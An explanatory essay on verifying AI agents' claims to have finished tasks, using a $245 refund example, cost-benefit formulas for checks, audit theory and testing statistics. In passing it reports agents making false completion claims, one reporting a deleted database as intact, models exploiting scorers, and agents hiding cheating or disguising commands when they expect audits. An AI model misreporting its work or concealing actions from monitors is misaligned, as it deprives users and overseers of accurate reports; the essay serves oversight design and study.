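# How much checking an AI agent's claim to have finished a task needs

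## What a completion claim is and the ways to check one

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, which are programs that let it search a database, send an email or move money. The model receives a goal and writes a request for a tool. A surrounding program, the harness, runs the tool and returns the result. The model reads the result and picks its next step, repeating this until it judges that it has finished and writes a final report. This design has no check outside the loop that can reject the output. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, object that it leaves one model to choose the strategy, choose and format each action, and decide whether the result is good enough.

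The final report normally contains a completion claim, a statement in words or in a status field that the agent has done what the user asked for. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, separates the transcript (everything the agent wrote and every tool call it made) from the outcome (the state the agent leaves the system in). A flight-booking agent may close with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. A false success is a completion claim that the outcome contradicts. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), false successes made up between 3% and 48% of failed runs on simulated customer-service tasks, depending on the setting.

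For example, a shop's support agent might end a conversation with "your refund of $245 has been processed" after a customer sends back one item from a $600 card order. The shop has roughly the rules that *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) sets for a simulated support desk: the agent must confirm who the customer is, find the order, consult the returns policy, check that the item qualifies, and only then refund the permitted amount.

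"Processed" could mean several things here. According to *Refund and cancel payments*, a documentation page from the payments company Stripe, a refund begins as a request to the customer's bank. If the shop's balance is too low, a card refund stays pending. The customer sees the money about five to ten business days later, and if the bank cannot complete the refund, the money can take up to 30 days to return to the shop. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, includes a case with the same ambiguity. A customer had repaid a loan, and the bank's records showed only a request to release its lien. One run of the agent told the customer that the lien "is being released", which the benchmark accepts. Another run wrote "has been released", which the benchmark marks as an unsupported completion claim.

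### What each check looks at

The easiest check is to read the tool's return code, the short status with which a program reports how it ended. By convention, 0 means success. In *RECEIPT*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 156 commands that ask a question before acting, with the input channel closed so that no answer could arrive. Eighteen of them (11.5%) returned 0 without doing what the command requested, which the paper calls a false return. In these cases, the program reads an end-of-input signal instead of a reply, takes its default answer, and exits normally. A deletion command, for example, leaves the files where they were. An agent that repeats a false return to the user produces a false success without inventing anything. Because the sample was limited to commands that ask questions, 11.5% is not a rate for tool calls in general.

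The problem also occurs away from the command line. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an agent that operates a coating machine, where each tool returns as soon as the control software accepts the request. A successful return "carries no information about its effect". The software once accepted a command and discarded it without logging it, so the caller believed a power supply was on while it stayed off. In the refund case, a successful return may likewise show only that the payment company accepted the request.

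A read-back fetches the record after the action to check whether it changed as intended. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes it as a read-only test of a postcondition that returns true, false or unknown. The test has to compare fields, because a record can exist and still be wrong or incomplete. For the refund, the postcondition would be that a refund exists for this order's charge, with an amount of $245 and a status of "succeeded". While the status is "pending", the test should return unknown.

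Treating an unknown result as false can be expensive. If the read-back queries an out-of-date copy of the database, the agent may conclude that the refund failed and issue it again. Stripe permits several refunds against one charge, up to the original amount, so a second $245 refund on a $600 order would go through. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues therefore attach an idempotency key to each request, a label that lets the server recognise a repeat and ignore it.

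A state check is broader, with a program outside the agent comparing the resulting records with the required ones. In a refund example in Anthropic's guide, the state check requires a resolved ticket and a processed refund, and a separate check on the tool calls requires an identity check and a refund of at most $100. Our $245 refund would pass the state check but fail the check on the tool calls. Somebody also has to know what the required records are. The designers of a test environment know this, but in a live shop a program would have to work out the right amount from the order and the policy, which is much of the agent's job.

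A model judge is a language model that reads a transcript or log and gives a verdict on whether the agent did the task. The errors it can catch depend on how much of the run it reads. If the agent refunds the correct amount but skips the eligibility check, its final reply in Mohammadi's simulation is identical to the reply in a correct run, so a judge that sees only the request and the reply cannot detect the error. A judge that reads every step can notice the missing call. A state check that compares only the final refund would pass this run because the recorded amount is correct. However, even the full transcript shows only what the tools returned, which may be false.

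An investigating verifier is a separate agent that gathers its own evidence by querying files, records or screens. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) built one from several language-model roles with restricted access to information. The role that writes the acceptance criteria sees the task and some data from before the run but not the agent's own account, so the agent cannot narrow the criteria to the part it completed. The system distinguishes "record" evidence, which comes from the logged tool calls, from "world" evidence, which comes from inspecting the delivered state. If only logged calls support the final outcome, the verdict is "unverified". For the refund, such a verifier would query the payment system. It still depends on models to interpret the task, and Sun and colleagues concede that a missed requirement or a badly chosen check can produce a wrong verdict.

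An agent could also supply a proof before it acts. The shop would write its refund rules in a formal language, the agent would submit a proof that the proposed refund satisfies them, and a small program would check every step. A valid proof could show that $245 does not exceed the price of the returned item and that the return fell inside the allowed window, provided that the prices and dates it starts from are correct. It could not show that the money was refunded, because the agent would not have issued the refund yet. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, notes that when a language model also writes the statement to be proved, the proof checker guarantees the steps but not that the model chose the right statement.

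A human reviewer can use any of these records, so the value of the review depends on which ones the reviewer opens. In the *Bank-World* case, a reviewer called Marcus looked at both sentences about the lien, and both went out to the customer. His approval of the wording did not confirm that anybody had signed the release.

### Before the action or after it

Read-backs and state checks run after the action, and a proof of the kind just described comes before it. Judges, verifiers and people can check at either point. In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), for instance, a second model approves or rejects each step a customer-service agent proposes. It is instructed to allow searches and reject any database change until the customer's identity is confirmed.

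A check before the action can prevent an irreversible loss, but it cannot confirm a completion claim. In an example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), a customer wanted $989.70 refunded to a Mastercard, although the customer had paid with a gift card. A program compared the proposed refund with the facts the agent had already looked up and rejected it, and the agent then corrected the request. A read-back would have caught the error only after the money was on its way to the wrong place. Stripe prevents this particular error by sending refunds only to the original payment method. It also allows some card refunds to be canceled for a short period, so a read-back within that period can still stop a wrong payment.

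*LedgerAgent* calls its pre-action check a gate. Afoud and Wu use the same word for something defined by how it works, whenever it runs. In their vocabulary:

- A *gate* is a fixed piece of program logic, such as a test that the refund does not exceed the order total. It needs no model call and always gives the same answer, but it passes anything that is wrong in a way its rule does not express.
- A *judge* is a model call that poses one question no gate can answer, such as whether the customer's photographs support the claim of damage. Its authority comes from the controller, the program that enforces the verdict. The model need not be especially reliable for the verdict to bind.
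- A *guard* controls the loop and evaluates nothing for correctness. A rule that refuses a second identical refund call is a guard.

An experiment that doesn't separate gates from guards can give misleading results, and Afoud and Wu report this limitation in their own. In a pilot with a small model, the plain agent answered none of ten questions, and a version with gates and guards answered eight. The plain agent kept calling the same tool until something external stopped it. A guard against repeated calls might have been enough to fix this, so the pilot doesn't show that verification caused the improvement.

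### What makes a check strong

How useful a check is depends on how often it accepts the kinds of false claims that matter, how independent it is from the agent, and how much of the claim it covers.

The false-accept rate is the share of wrong or missing work that a check passes. An average over all errors can mislead badly. Mohammadi's rule-based checker caught 200 of 300 planted faults, an overall false-accept rate of one third, but it caught every fault of four types and none of the other two. One of the missed types was an invented promise in the reply to the customer, so the checker's false-accept rate for invented promises was 100%. The false-accept rate also means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of correct work that the check rejects. One small model in the same test flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged all 100 of the correct ones.

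Independence is the degree to which a checker's errors are unrelated to those of the agent or of other checkers. If two checks each pass 10% of false claims, only 1% get past both when their errors are unrelated, but 10% do when both checks pass the same false claims. Yin argues that another language model's answer is external to the agent but not independent of it, because the same mechanism generates the errors of both. Afoud and Wu give this as the reason their judges, which were copies of the model that did the work, were weak. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies the idea to whole audits, grading an auditor on who it is, what software it shares with the audited system, and how hard its evidence would be to fake. The lowest of the three grades becomes the overall grade, so a regulator's auditor that runs the audited company's own model on self-reported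 logs gets zero. A checker written as ordinary code can also lack independence, since its author may have misread the specification in the same way as whoever configured the agent.

Coverage is how much of the claim the check tests. The refund claim has four parts: a record changed, it was the right record, nothing else changed, and the agent followed policy. The last two are easy to forget. In an airline task from *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), a GPT-5 agent issued a compensation certificate for exactly the required $150 but scored zero because it had also changed the customer's flights. The policy was ambiguous, so the agent had a reason to change them, but the database was still different. Yin calls this general weakness the completeness blind spot, meaning that confirming a proposed item is correct does not show that nothing was missed. A read-back that finds the $245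 refund will miss a second refund unless it also checks for one.

An agent can violate policy even when the final records are correct. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a refund that needs recorded approval from the finance department. The user says Finance agreed on a call that morning, but no record of this exists, so the agent must not confirm the refund. *AgentFaultBench* (2026) likewise withholds full success from a run that leaves the right files but skips the required reading or verification steps.

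| Check | A refund exists | It is the right refund | Nothing else changed | Policy was followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return code | Only that the tool reported success | No | No | No |
| Read-back | Yes | If it compares the fields | No | No |
| State check | Yes | Yes | If it compares all affected records | Only where the records show it |
| Model judge, reply only | No | No | No | Rarely |
| Model judge, full transcript | As far as the tool results are true | As far as the tool results are true | Only changes that appear in the transcript | Yes, for logged steps |
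| Investigating verifier | Yes | Yes | As far as it looks | If it can reach the policy and the logs |
| Proof before the action | No | Only that the request is right | Only side effects that the rules describe | Yes, for formal rules |
| Human review | Depends on what the reviewer opens | Same | Same | Same |

The entries describe a well-built check of each kind.

### What is at stake in the claim

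How strong a check needs to be depends on the stakes, meaning the loss if someone accepts a false claim. A check can be worth at most that loss multiplied by the chance that the claim is false. The stakes depend on how large the loss is, whether it can be reversed, how far the error spreads, and how long it goes unnoticed.

For one refund the loss is about $245, and the shop can usually fix the error by paying again. But errors can quickly affect many customers. Stripe's dashboard lets a user refund many payments at once, and an agent that misreads the returns policy may misread it in every conversation. Errors also take longer to detect than one might expect, because customers know that refunds take a week or two, so a refund that never started looks just like a slow one. In a case from Yang and colleagues, a script for changing a database asked for confirmation, received none, deleted the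 database and returned 0. The agent reported that the rows "are still present". Without a backup, nobody could reverse the deletion, and it would affect every user of the service.

### Why there is no agreed ranking of checks

Published rankings of checks by strength conflict. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) proposes a five-level ladder with deterministic tests at the top, followed by rules applied to text, "field truth" that arrives late (such as a real customer's response), a model judge, and finally a human checkpoint, which Macedo labels "supervision, not a check". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) also lists human review last in a table that Roitman describes as ordered by reliability, but the table calls it "Gold standard". A few lines later, he gives compilers and test suites the same title. Anthropic's guide describes human graders as having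 "Gold standard quality" and uses them to calibrate model graders, but notes that they are slow and expensive.

Yin sorts checks by the ground truth behind the verdict. Level 0 is the model's own word, level 1 is rules derived from the task's text, and level 2 is an independent objective source. Levels 3 and 4 are for formal systems that can show nothing was missed within a defined area. Level 5, completeness for any property, is impossible. *AgentStripes* (2026), which rates whole agents rather than single claims, gives credit according to how strongly a rating was checked, and describes these credits as "uncalibrated ordinal conventions". It separately considers who did the checking, so an agent can reach the stripe 7 rating only with independent testing.

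These schemes disagree largely because they measure different things. Macedo gives most weight to whether a check can run at once and unattended, Anthropic to whether it matches expert judgment, and Yin to where the truth comes from. For the refund, a text rule that tests whether the agent's reply states the amount the policy allows sits at Macedo's second level, above the customer's later confirmation that the money arrived. Yin's scale reverses the order, because the bank's record of the payment is an objective source and the text rule doesn't check the payment.

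## When a check is worth its cost

A strong check can cost more than the errors it would catch, so a ranking by strength doesn't settle which one to buy. For a check that runs after the action, the choice depends on seven quantities:

- p, the chance that the completion claim is false
- d, the detection rate, which is the share of false claims that the check catches (one minus the false-accept rate)
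- L, the loss if a false claim goes undetected
- R, the cost of repair if the check catches it, including any damage that nobody can undo
- f, the false-alarm rate
- W, the cost of one false alarm, such as the time an employee spends investigating a correct refund
- c, the price of running the check once

Without the check, the expected loss from a claim is p·L. With it, the operator always pays c. A false claim then costs R if the check catches it and L if it doesn't, and a true claim costs W whenever the check raises a false alarm. Subtracting the second total from the first gives the value of the check:

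p·d·(L − R) − (1 − p)·f·W − c

Suppose that 5% of an agent's claims are false and that a read-back catches 90% of those. An undetected false claim costs $200, while one that is caught costs $20 to repair. The read-back costs five cents to run and also flags 2% of the true claims, at $5 each. Catching false claims then saves an average of $8.10 per claim checked, false alarms cost about ten cents, and the net benefit is about $8. The read-back would still break even if only one claim in roughly 1,080 were false. Rough estimates of these rates and costs are therefore usually good enough for a cheap automatic check on an action with moderate stakes.

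The term L − R makes timing important. If nobody can repair the damage, R equals L and the first term is zero. A check made after the action then has negative value, however accurate it is, because it prevents no loss from that action, so the check has to come before the action. A later check could still protect other actions. For example, discovering that a script has deleted one database may stop somebody from running it on the next. R can also rise with time. Once a shop can no longer cancel a mistaken refund, it has to ask the customer for the money, and the same read-back is worth less.

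### What a second check adds

A second check should be judged on the errors that the first one misses. In the example, 500 of every 10,000 claims are false, and the read-back passes 50 of them. It also passes 9,310 of the 9,500 true claims, so the chance that a passed claim is false is 50 in 9,360, or about 0.5%.

If a person can review each passed claim for $4 and catch 80% of the remaining errors, the review is worth its cost only when 0.5% × 80% × (L − R) exceeds $4, which happens once L is above roughly $960. Accounting for the reviewer's false alarms would raise that figure. Without the read-back, the same review would be worth its cost once L is above about $120. The threshold is higher with the read-back because it has already removed most of the errors the reviewer would have found.

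This multiplication, which resembles the audit risk model that financial auditors use, must use the reviewer's catch rate for the false claims that remain after the read-back. A reviewer who catches 80% of false claims in general may catch far fewer of those. For example, the read-back might compare the amount and status of each refund, so that the 50 errors it misses are refunds for items that didn't qualify. A reviewer who opens the same payment record will see a correct amount and approve it. This reviewer could catch 400 of the 450 errors that the read-back catches and none of the other 50. The reviewer's overall catch rate is still 80%, but the second check loses $4 per claim however high the stakes are. If the reviewer caught a tenth of the remaining 50, the second check would start to pay when the stakes reached about $7,500, instead of $960.

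The operator should ask what the second checker looks at that the first did not. Opening the order history and the returns policy would help catch ineligible items, but reading the payment record more carefully would not.

### Information that can change a decision

Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) sets out the general theory behind this formula. The value of information is the most that a decision maker would pay for it before choosing. For someone who cares only about expected loss, this is the expected loss of the best choice without the information, minus the expected loss of the best choice with it. Before subtracting the price of the information, this value can't be negative, because the decision maker can always ignore what they learn.

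But a check has no value if the agent will take the same action whatever the result, as Wang, Wang and colleagues prove in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026). Some results raise the estimated risk of the action and others lower it, and on average these changes cancel out. A planner that scored each check by how much it reduced the risk of a fixed action would never run one. For completion claims, this means that a read-back is wasted effort if nobody follows up its failures. The formula above assumes that somebody repairs every false claim the check catches.

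Wang and colleagues study agents that act on stored memories. In their main example, an agent saved a shipping address sixty days ago, with a recorded confidence of 0.72. If the agent is sending routine printed documents, rechecking is more trouble than an error would be. If it is sending something valuable, it should confirm the address first, and decline to ship if it can't. The memory is the same in both cases, so no score computed from the memory alone can give the right answer in both.

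Their Proposition 1 formalizes this for an agent whose premise is false with probability p. The agent can proceed, decline for a fixed penalty, or run one check, which also carries a penalty and gives the right answer with probability r whether or not the premise is true. As the loss from acting on a false premise rises, the best first move changes from proceeding to checking, and then to declining without checking.

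Take p = 0.1, r = 0.9, a check that costs 1 and a cost of 20 for declining. The check confirms the premise 82% of the time, and the chance that the premise is false then drops to 1.2%. The other 18% of the time the check contradicts the premise, and the chance rises to 50%. The expected costs are:

| Loss if the premise is false | Proceed | Verify, then decide | Decline | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
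| 20 | 2 | 3 | 20 | Proceed |
| 100 | 10 | 5.6 | 20 | Verify |
| 1,000 | 100 | 14.6 | 20 | Verify |
| 2,000 | 200 | 21 | 20 | Decline |

In the two middle rows, the agent proceeds if the check confirms the premise and declines if the check contradicts it. If θ is the loss from a false premise, the expected loss from verifying is 4.6 + 0.01·θ, made up of 1 for the check, 0.01·θ for the errors it misses, and 3.6 (18% of 20) for the cases in which the agent declines. Proceeding without a check has an expected loss of 0.1·θ, which is lower than that of verifying when θ is below about 51. Declining without a check loses 20, which is lower than the expected loss from verifying once θ is above 1,540.

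### Why a noisy check cannot license a very costly action

The upper threshold may seem odd, since high stakes are usually a reason to check more. But even after a confirmation, the premise is false 1.2% of the time. When the loss is above 1,640, a 1.2% chance of it is worse than the cost of declining, so the agent would decline even after good news. No result can change its decision, and the check is worthless. (The threshold is 1,540 and not 1,640 because the agent also has to recover the price of the check.)

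A more reliable check raises the largest loss at which verifying is worthwhile. With a reliability of 0.99 and everything else unchanged, that limit is 16,840. With a perfect check there is no limit, as long as the check costs less than 18, which is the cost of declining multiplied by the chance that the premise is true.

Two checks can be worth running together even when neither is worth running alone. Suppose the loss is 5,000, so that a single check with a reliability of 0.9 is useless. If the agent runs a second, independent check after the first confirms, and proceeds only when both confirm, the remaining chance of error is about 0.14%. The expected cost of this plan is 12.2, compared with 20 for declining at once. Wang and colleagues note that a planner that looks only one check ahead will miss such pairs, so they add a two-step search. The gain disappears if both checks make the same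 errors, because the chance of error after two confirmations is then still 1.2%.

Wang and colleagues state the result for memories, but the derivation applies to any premise, including a completion claim that later actions rely on. An operator could accept "The backup has finished" unchecked when sending a status message, but might require a test that restores files from the backup before wiping the old disk. If the only check available were the tool's return code, it would be better to keep the old disk.

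Before an action, the agent or operator can decline to take it. Once the agent reports that it has acted, the operator can only decline to build on the report. For an irreversible action, the proposition therefore applies to the agent's premises before it acts, such as that the item qualifies or that this is the right database. The completion claim comes too late to inform the decision to act.

### Errors that later steps inherit

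Agents often build on each other's claims. One might write a specification, a second the code and a third the documentation, and an error that nobody catches in the specification carries into the rest. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, model such a chain. Each piece of work is either sound or corrupted. A step creates a new error with probability g. If its input is already corrupted, a check catches this with probability ρ, and otherwise the output inherits the corruption. If m is the share of corrupted work at one step, the share at the next is:

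g + (1 − g)·(1 − ρ)·m

If each step has a 10% chance of introducing an error (g = 10%) and there are no checks, 41% of the work is corrupted after five steps and 93% after 25. If a check at each step catches 60% of corrupted inputs, the share levels off at about 16%. Even perfect checks would leave 10% corrupted, because in this model a check inspects a step's input and can't repair an error that the step itself introduces.

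To choose between checks of different strength, Anand and Singh compare each level with the one below it. The stronger check is worth its extra price if that price is no more than

λ·(1 − g)·μ·(increase in catch rate)

where λ is the penalty for a corrupted output and μ is the chance that the input is corrupted. The factor 1 − g is there because catching a bad input achieves nothing if the step then makes a new error. For instance, with a penalty of $200, g at 10% and a 35% chance of a corrupted input, raising the catch rate from 20% to 60% is worth up to about $25 per step. If only 5% of inputs are corrupted, it is worth $3.60. An operator with several levels to choose from should also compare total costs, since a small improvement at one level may be followed by a large one at the next.

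This rule holds μ fixed. Anand and Singh warn against using it that way for a whole chain, because better checks upstream also lower the share of corrupted inputs downstream. If every step in a long chain moves from the 20% check to the 60% check, the corrupted share falls from 36% to 16%. At $200 per corrupted output, this saves about $40 per step, compared with about $26 by the one-step rule. An operator who judges each check separately can therefore buy too little checking early in a pipeline.

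The model also covers a check that shares a fault with the work. A test runner takes few resources, but if the tool underneath it has degraded, the runner catches far fewer errors, and the operator sees only indirect signs of the degradation. In one of Anand and Singh's settings, the runner is the best choice until the chance of degradation reaches about 35%. Above that, a check that takes more resources but doesn't use the tool is better. If the checks' resource requirements are set differently, the best choice above the threshold can be no check at all. All of these numbers come from simulations of the model's equations, so they confirm the algebra but don't estimate how real agents behave.

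### Random spot checks

If checks only find and repair errors, picking claims to check at random has no advantage. Checking a random half of the claims gives half the benefit for half the effort, so the operator should check every claim if the average check is worth the effort and none if it isn't. Spot checks can still make sense if the budget is too small to cover every claim, if the operator wants to estimate how often claims are false, or if the prospect of a check makes the agent report more honestly.

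*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) is the classic economic analysis of this third effect. In its model, an entrepreneur knows how much a project has earned, but an investor can find out only if somebody pays for an audit. If audits can't be chosen at random, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The entrepreneur pays a fixed amount when earnings are good, and an audit takes place only when the entrepreneur reports bad earnings.

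Townsend then shows that a random audit can do better. In his example, earnings are either high or low, and an entrepreneur whom an audit catches hiding high earnings loses everything. That penalty is severe enough to keep entrepreneurs honest even if the chance of auditing a low report is slightly below 100%, and each skipped audit saves money. As a simpler example, if a contractor gains $100 from a false invoice that nobody checks and loses $400 if someone checks it, checking one invoice in five is enough to remove the expected gain.

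This result depends on the audit being error-free, as Townsend assumes, and on both sides knowing its probability in advance. In *Disputes, Debt and Equity*, Duncan and Nolan (2017) find that when the parties can dispute a report, the best contracts instead limit penalties and avoid random monitoring, even if the lender can commit to it. The same concern applies to AI agents, because it is often unclear whether their work is finished. A rare but severe penalty is hard to defend if the check sometimes mistakes a pending refund for a missing one.

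### Whether deterrence works on a trained model

A contractor who expects an audit can change their behavior before it happens. A deployed language model normally has fixed weights, so catching it in a false claim doesn't change the model that runs the next task. It also has no income to lose. If checks deter false claims at all, they must do so through training or through what the model infers about checks from its current task.

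*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as having an incentive toward a behavior only if the training signal makes that behavior more likely. The paper applies the economist Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offense against the chance and severity of punishment. A "solver" model produces answers and an "auditor" model selects which to inspect. Training favors honest work when the probability of an audit, multiplied by the difference in reward between honest work and detected misconduct, exceeds the extra reward from misconduct. If that extra reward is 1 and the difference is 5, the audit rate must be above 20%.

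The auditor's behavior also depends on rewards. Suppose it gains 5 points for each catch, loses 1 for each audit and loses another 1 for each false alarm. Once the solver is honest more than two-thirds of the time, audits lose points on average, so training discourages them and the solver can again gain from misconduct. Agarwal and colleagues find no stable equilibrium in the usual case, so they keep adjusting the rewards during training. On programming tasks, this reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's hallucinations by up to 52%. The experiment supports adjusting both models' rewards together, but it doesn't isolate the effect of more frequent audits.

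Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained a small model against an automatic scorer that it could exploit. They also audited a random share of its answers with a more reliable scorer, and fined the model when its original score was exaggerated. They raised the fine as they lowered the audit rate to keep the expected fine the same. Under Becker's theory, a rare large fine should then work as well as a frequent small one.

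Auditing fewer answers worked less well, even with a larger fine. With audits of 20% of answers, judges preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 71.4% of the time. With audits of 2% and a fine ten times as large, they did so 67.2% of the time, barely more than the 66.6% without audits. Wang, Du and colleagues attribute part of this to noise, since a few heavily fined answers dominated individual training updates. In Townsend's contract the threat of an audit is enough, but a model in training has to encounter the penalty often enough to learn from it. The models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters and the audits concerned the quality of answers, so the exact rates shouldn't be applied to completion claims.

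Audits can help even when they don't cover everything. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a half-billion-parameter model had to replace a sequence of digits, and the automatic verifier checked only the last two. Ordinary training raised the reward while correctness fell. Correcting the reward with audits raised correctness, even when the audit probability was 0.25.

Penalties can also teach a model to avoid detection. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, argues from a mathematical model that penalizing detected cheating can restore honest work on tasks that an agent is confident it can do. On tasks it doubts it can do, the penalty may encourage it to hide its cheating unless the monitor catches nearly all cheating. He suggests also rewarding agents for honestly reporting that a task can't be done, and spot-checking some of those reports so that agents don't give up on feasible work.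 The theory has not yet been tested directly in language-model training. Hochberg reanalyzed published training runs and found that the largest failures were less common at higher penalties, so those runs don't show that penalties made concealment worse.

*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* argues on theoretical grounds that an AI's uncertainty about whether a task is real or a test can discipline its behavior and can also lead a misaligned system to reveal itself. But Hochberg points out that language models often recognize when they are being evaluated. Expecting an audit doesn't reliably make agents honest either. Hochberg describes a July 2026 incident at OpenAI in which agents wrongly believed that a scorer would audit their transcripts, and some disguised commands they had run.

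A company that uses somebody else's model would be unwise to rely on spot checks for deterrence, but it can use them to measure the error rate and catch some errors. The model's developer can use audit results in training, provided the audits are frequent and hard to evade.

### The inputs that are hardest to know

An operator can usually measure the cost of a check, and can estimate the cost of a false alarm from a few weeks of work. The chance that a claim is false, p, is harder to estimate because published figures often measure something else. For example, the range of 3% to 48% for simulated customer service is the share of failed runs that ended in a completion claim. If 20% of all runs fail and every successful run also ends in a completion claim, p is between about 0.7% and 11%.

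The uncertainty in p hardly affects the case for the five-cent read-back, which is worth about $1 per claim if p is at the low end and $17 if it is at the high end. It matters much more for the $4 human look that follows, which becomes worth its cost at stakes of about $430 if p is at the high end and about $6,600 if it is at the low end.

A model's stated confidence isn't enough to decide whether to check its claim. When Wang and colleagues compared recorded confidence in stored memories with the facts, the average gap was 32 percentage points. When their decision rule, AMV-Guard, used those raw figures, it ran no checks and allowed harmful actions in 66% of cases. Adjusting the figures using past cases with known outcomes reduced the gap to 8 points. An operator needs similar records for completion claims, and random spot checks are a straightforward way to collect them. About 1,800 sampled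 claims, each checked by a method the operator trusts, are enough to estimate a 5% error rate to within one percentage point.

L is hard to estimate for a different reason: much of the loss is never recorded. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that somebody often has to set the loss by hand, and that their simulators leave out damage to reputation, harm to people downstream and delayed effects. A figure that is too low shifts claims from "verify" to "proceed" without any visible error. Averages can also mislead, since an average loss of $200 might come from 99 claims at about $100 and one at $10,000. In the first worked example, a human check would then be worthwhile only for the large claim. An expected loss also understates the stakes for a business that could not survive the worst case.

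Dependence between checkers is probably the hardest of the three, because it can't be inferred from each checker's own error rate. Anand and Singh simulated groups of agents that sometimes suffered the same fault at the same time. As these shared faults became more common, the correlation between the agents' errors rose from about zero to 0.47, but the average share of corrupted work stayed at about 17%.

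To measure dependence, an operator has to run both checkers on the same claims and count the false ones that both accept, which are rare. In the first worked example, the read-back passes a false claim once in every 200 claims, so collecting 100 of these misses takes about 20,000 claims whose true outcome someone has established by other means. Few operators will have that many, particularly for the high-stakes actions where a second check matters most. Automated checkers have shared errors in experiments, which is a reason not to assume independence by default. A cautious operator can instead calculate the smallest share of the read-back's misses that the second checker must catch to be worth its price. At stakes of $5,000, the $4 look has to catch 15% of them to break even, which is a much easier standard to meet than 80%.

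## What tests, monitors and proofs can establish

Operators usually start with tests to measure how often an agent fails, or how often a checker misses a failure. A test runs a system on a chosen input and checks the result with an oracle, the software-testing term for whatever decides whether a result is correct. A good oracle is often harder to find than good inputs. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys this difficulty.

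An oracle can come from a formal specification, from related information such as an older version of the program, or from general knowledge that some events, such as crashes, are almost always wrong. If none of these is available, a person has to judge the result. Watching for crashes wouldn't reveal that the agent had refunded $254 instead of the correct $245. A tester who doesn't know the right amount could still check whether returning two items together gives the same total as returning them separately. This would catch some arithmetic errors, but an agent that always refunds 10% too much would pass. To catch every wrong amount, the oracle has to calculate the right one from the order and the policy.

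A passing test shows that the system gave an acceptable result for one input on one occasion. The occasion matters because a language model can respond differently to the same input. Testing every input is rarely possible. A function that takes just two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, which would take 585 years to test at a billion per second. Any conclusion about untested inputs therefore depends on assuming that they behave like the tested ones. This is risky, particularly when an agent can see the tests and write code that handles only those cases.

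### How many clean runs show that failures are rare

Testers can replace this assumption with a statistical one by drawing test cases at random from the cases that the agent will face in use. Suppose the agent fails in a fraction q of these cases. The chance that it succeeds n times in a row is then (1 − q)ⁿ. After n successes and no failures, testers can rule out any q that would have made this result very unlikely. If "very unlikely" means a chance below 5%, the limit is the q for which

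(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so

q ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if an agent completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. For example, 300 clean trials bound the failure rate at about 1%. A bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, or about 47,000 trials if one fails. The 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were above 3/n, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the agent is this reliable.

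The bound also holds only if the oracle detects every failure. If it detects only a fraction d of them, the bound becomes 3/(d·n), so an oracle that misses half of all failures doubles the number of trials needed for the same bound. If it never detects some type of failure, as Mohammadi's rule-based checker never detected invented promises, no number of trials gives a bound for that type.

The trials also have to be representative. If 2% of a shop's returns involve gift cards, 30,000 random trials include about 600 of them. Even if all 600 succeed, the failure rate for gift-card returns could be as high as 0.5%. A fraudster who discovers a weakness there can make such returns much more common than they were in the test. If the shop changes the model, the prompt or a tool, strictly speaking it has to start the count again.

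Even 30,000 clean trials may not be reassuring when failures are expensive. If a failure costs $1 million, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 still means an expected loss of $100 per action.

Butler and Finelli considered much stricter requirements in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A common target for software that could kill people is less than one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Even a thousand copies running in parallel would need about 340 years. Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods can't measure reliability at this level. They also found that models that extrapolate from the declining number of bugs still need too much testing. Running several separately written versions didn't solve the problem either, because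 it helps only if the versions fail independently, and experiments can't establish independence at such low failure rates. Aviation therefore also relies on other evidence, including rules on how much of the code the tests must exercise.

### Why a successful tool call doesn't show that the task is done

Tests of the separate parts of a system leave open whether the parts did the whole job together. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, illustrate this with a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B:

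1. The program reads the file from A's disk.
2. A's communication software splits it into packets.
3. The network carries the packets to B.
4. B's communication software reassembles the data.
5. The program writes the data to B's disk.

Computer A's disk may return bad data, software on either computer may copy the data incorrectly, or a processor or memory chip may have a momentary fault. The network may lose, change or duplicate packets, and either computer may crash partway through.

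Saltzer and colleagues recommend an end-to-end check. After the last step, B reads the finished copy back from its own disk and calculates a checksum, a short number that depends on the whole contents of the file. A compares it with the original's checksum and declares the transfer complete only if they match. If they don't, the program tries again. The designer could instead protect each step separately with duplicate copies and retries, but this means writing correct software for every step, including steps that belong to other people's programs.

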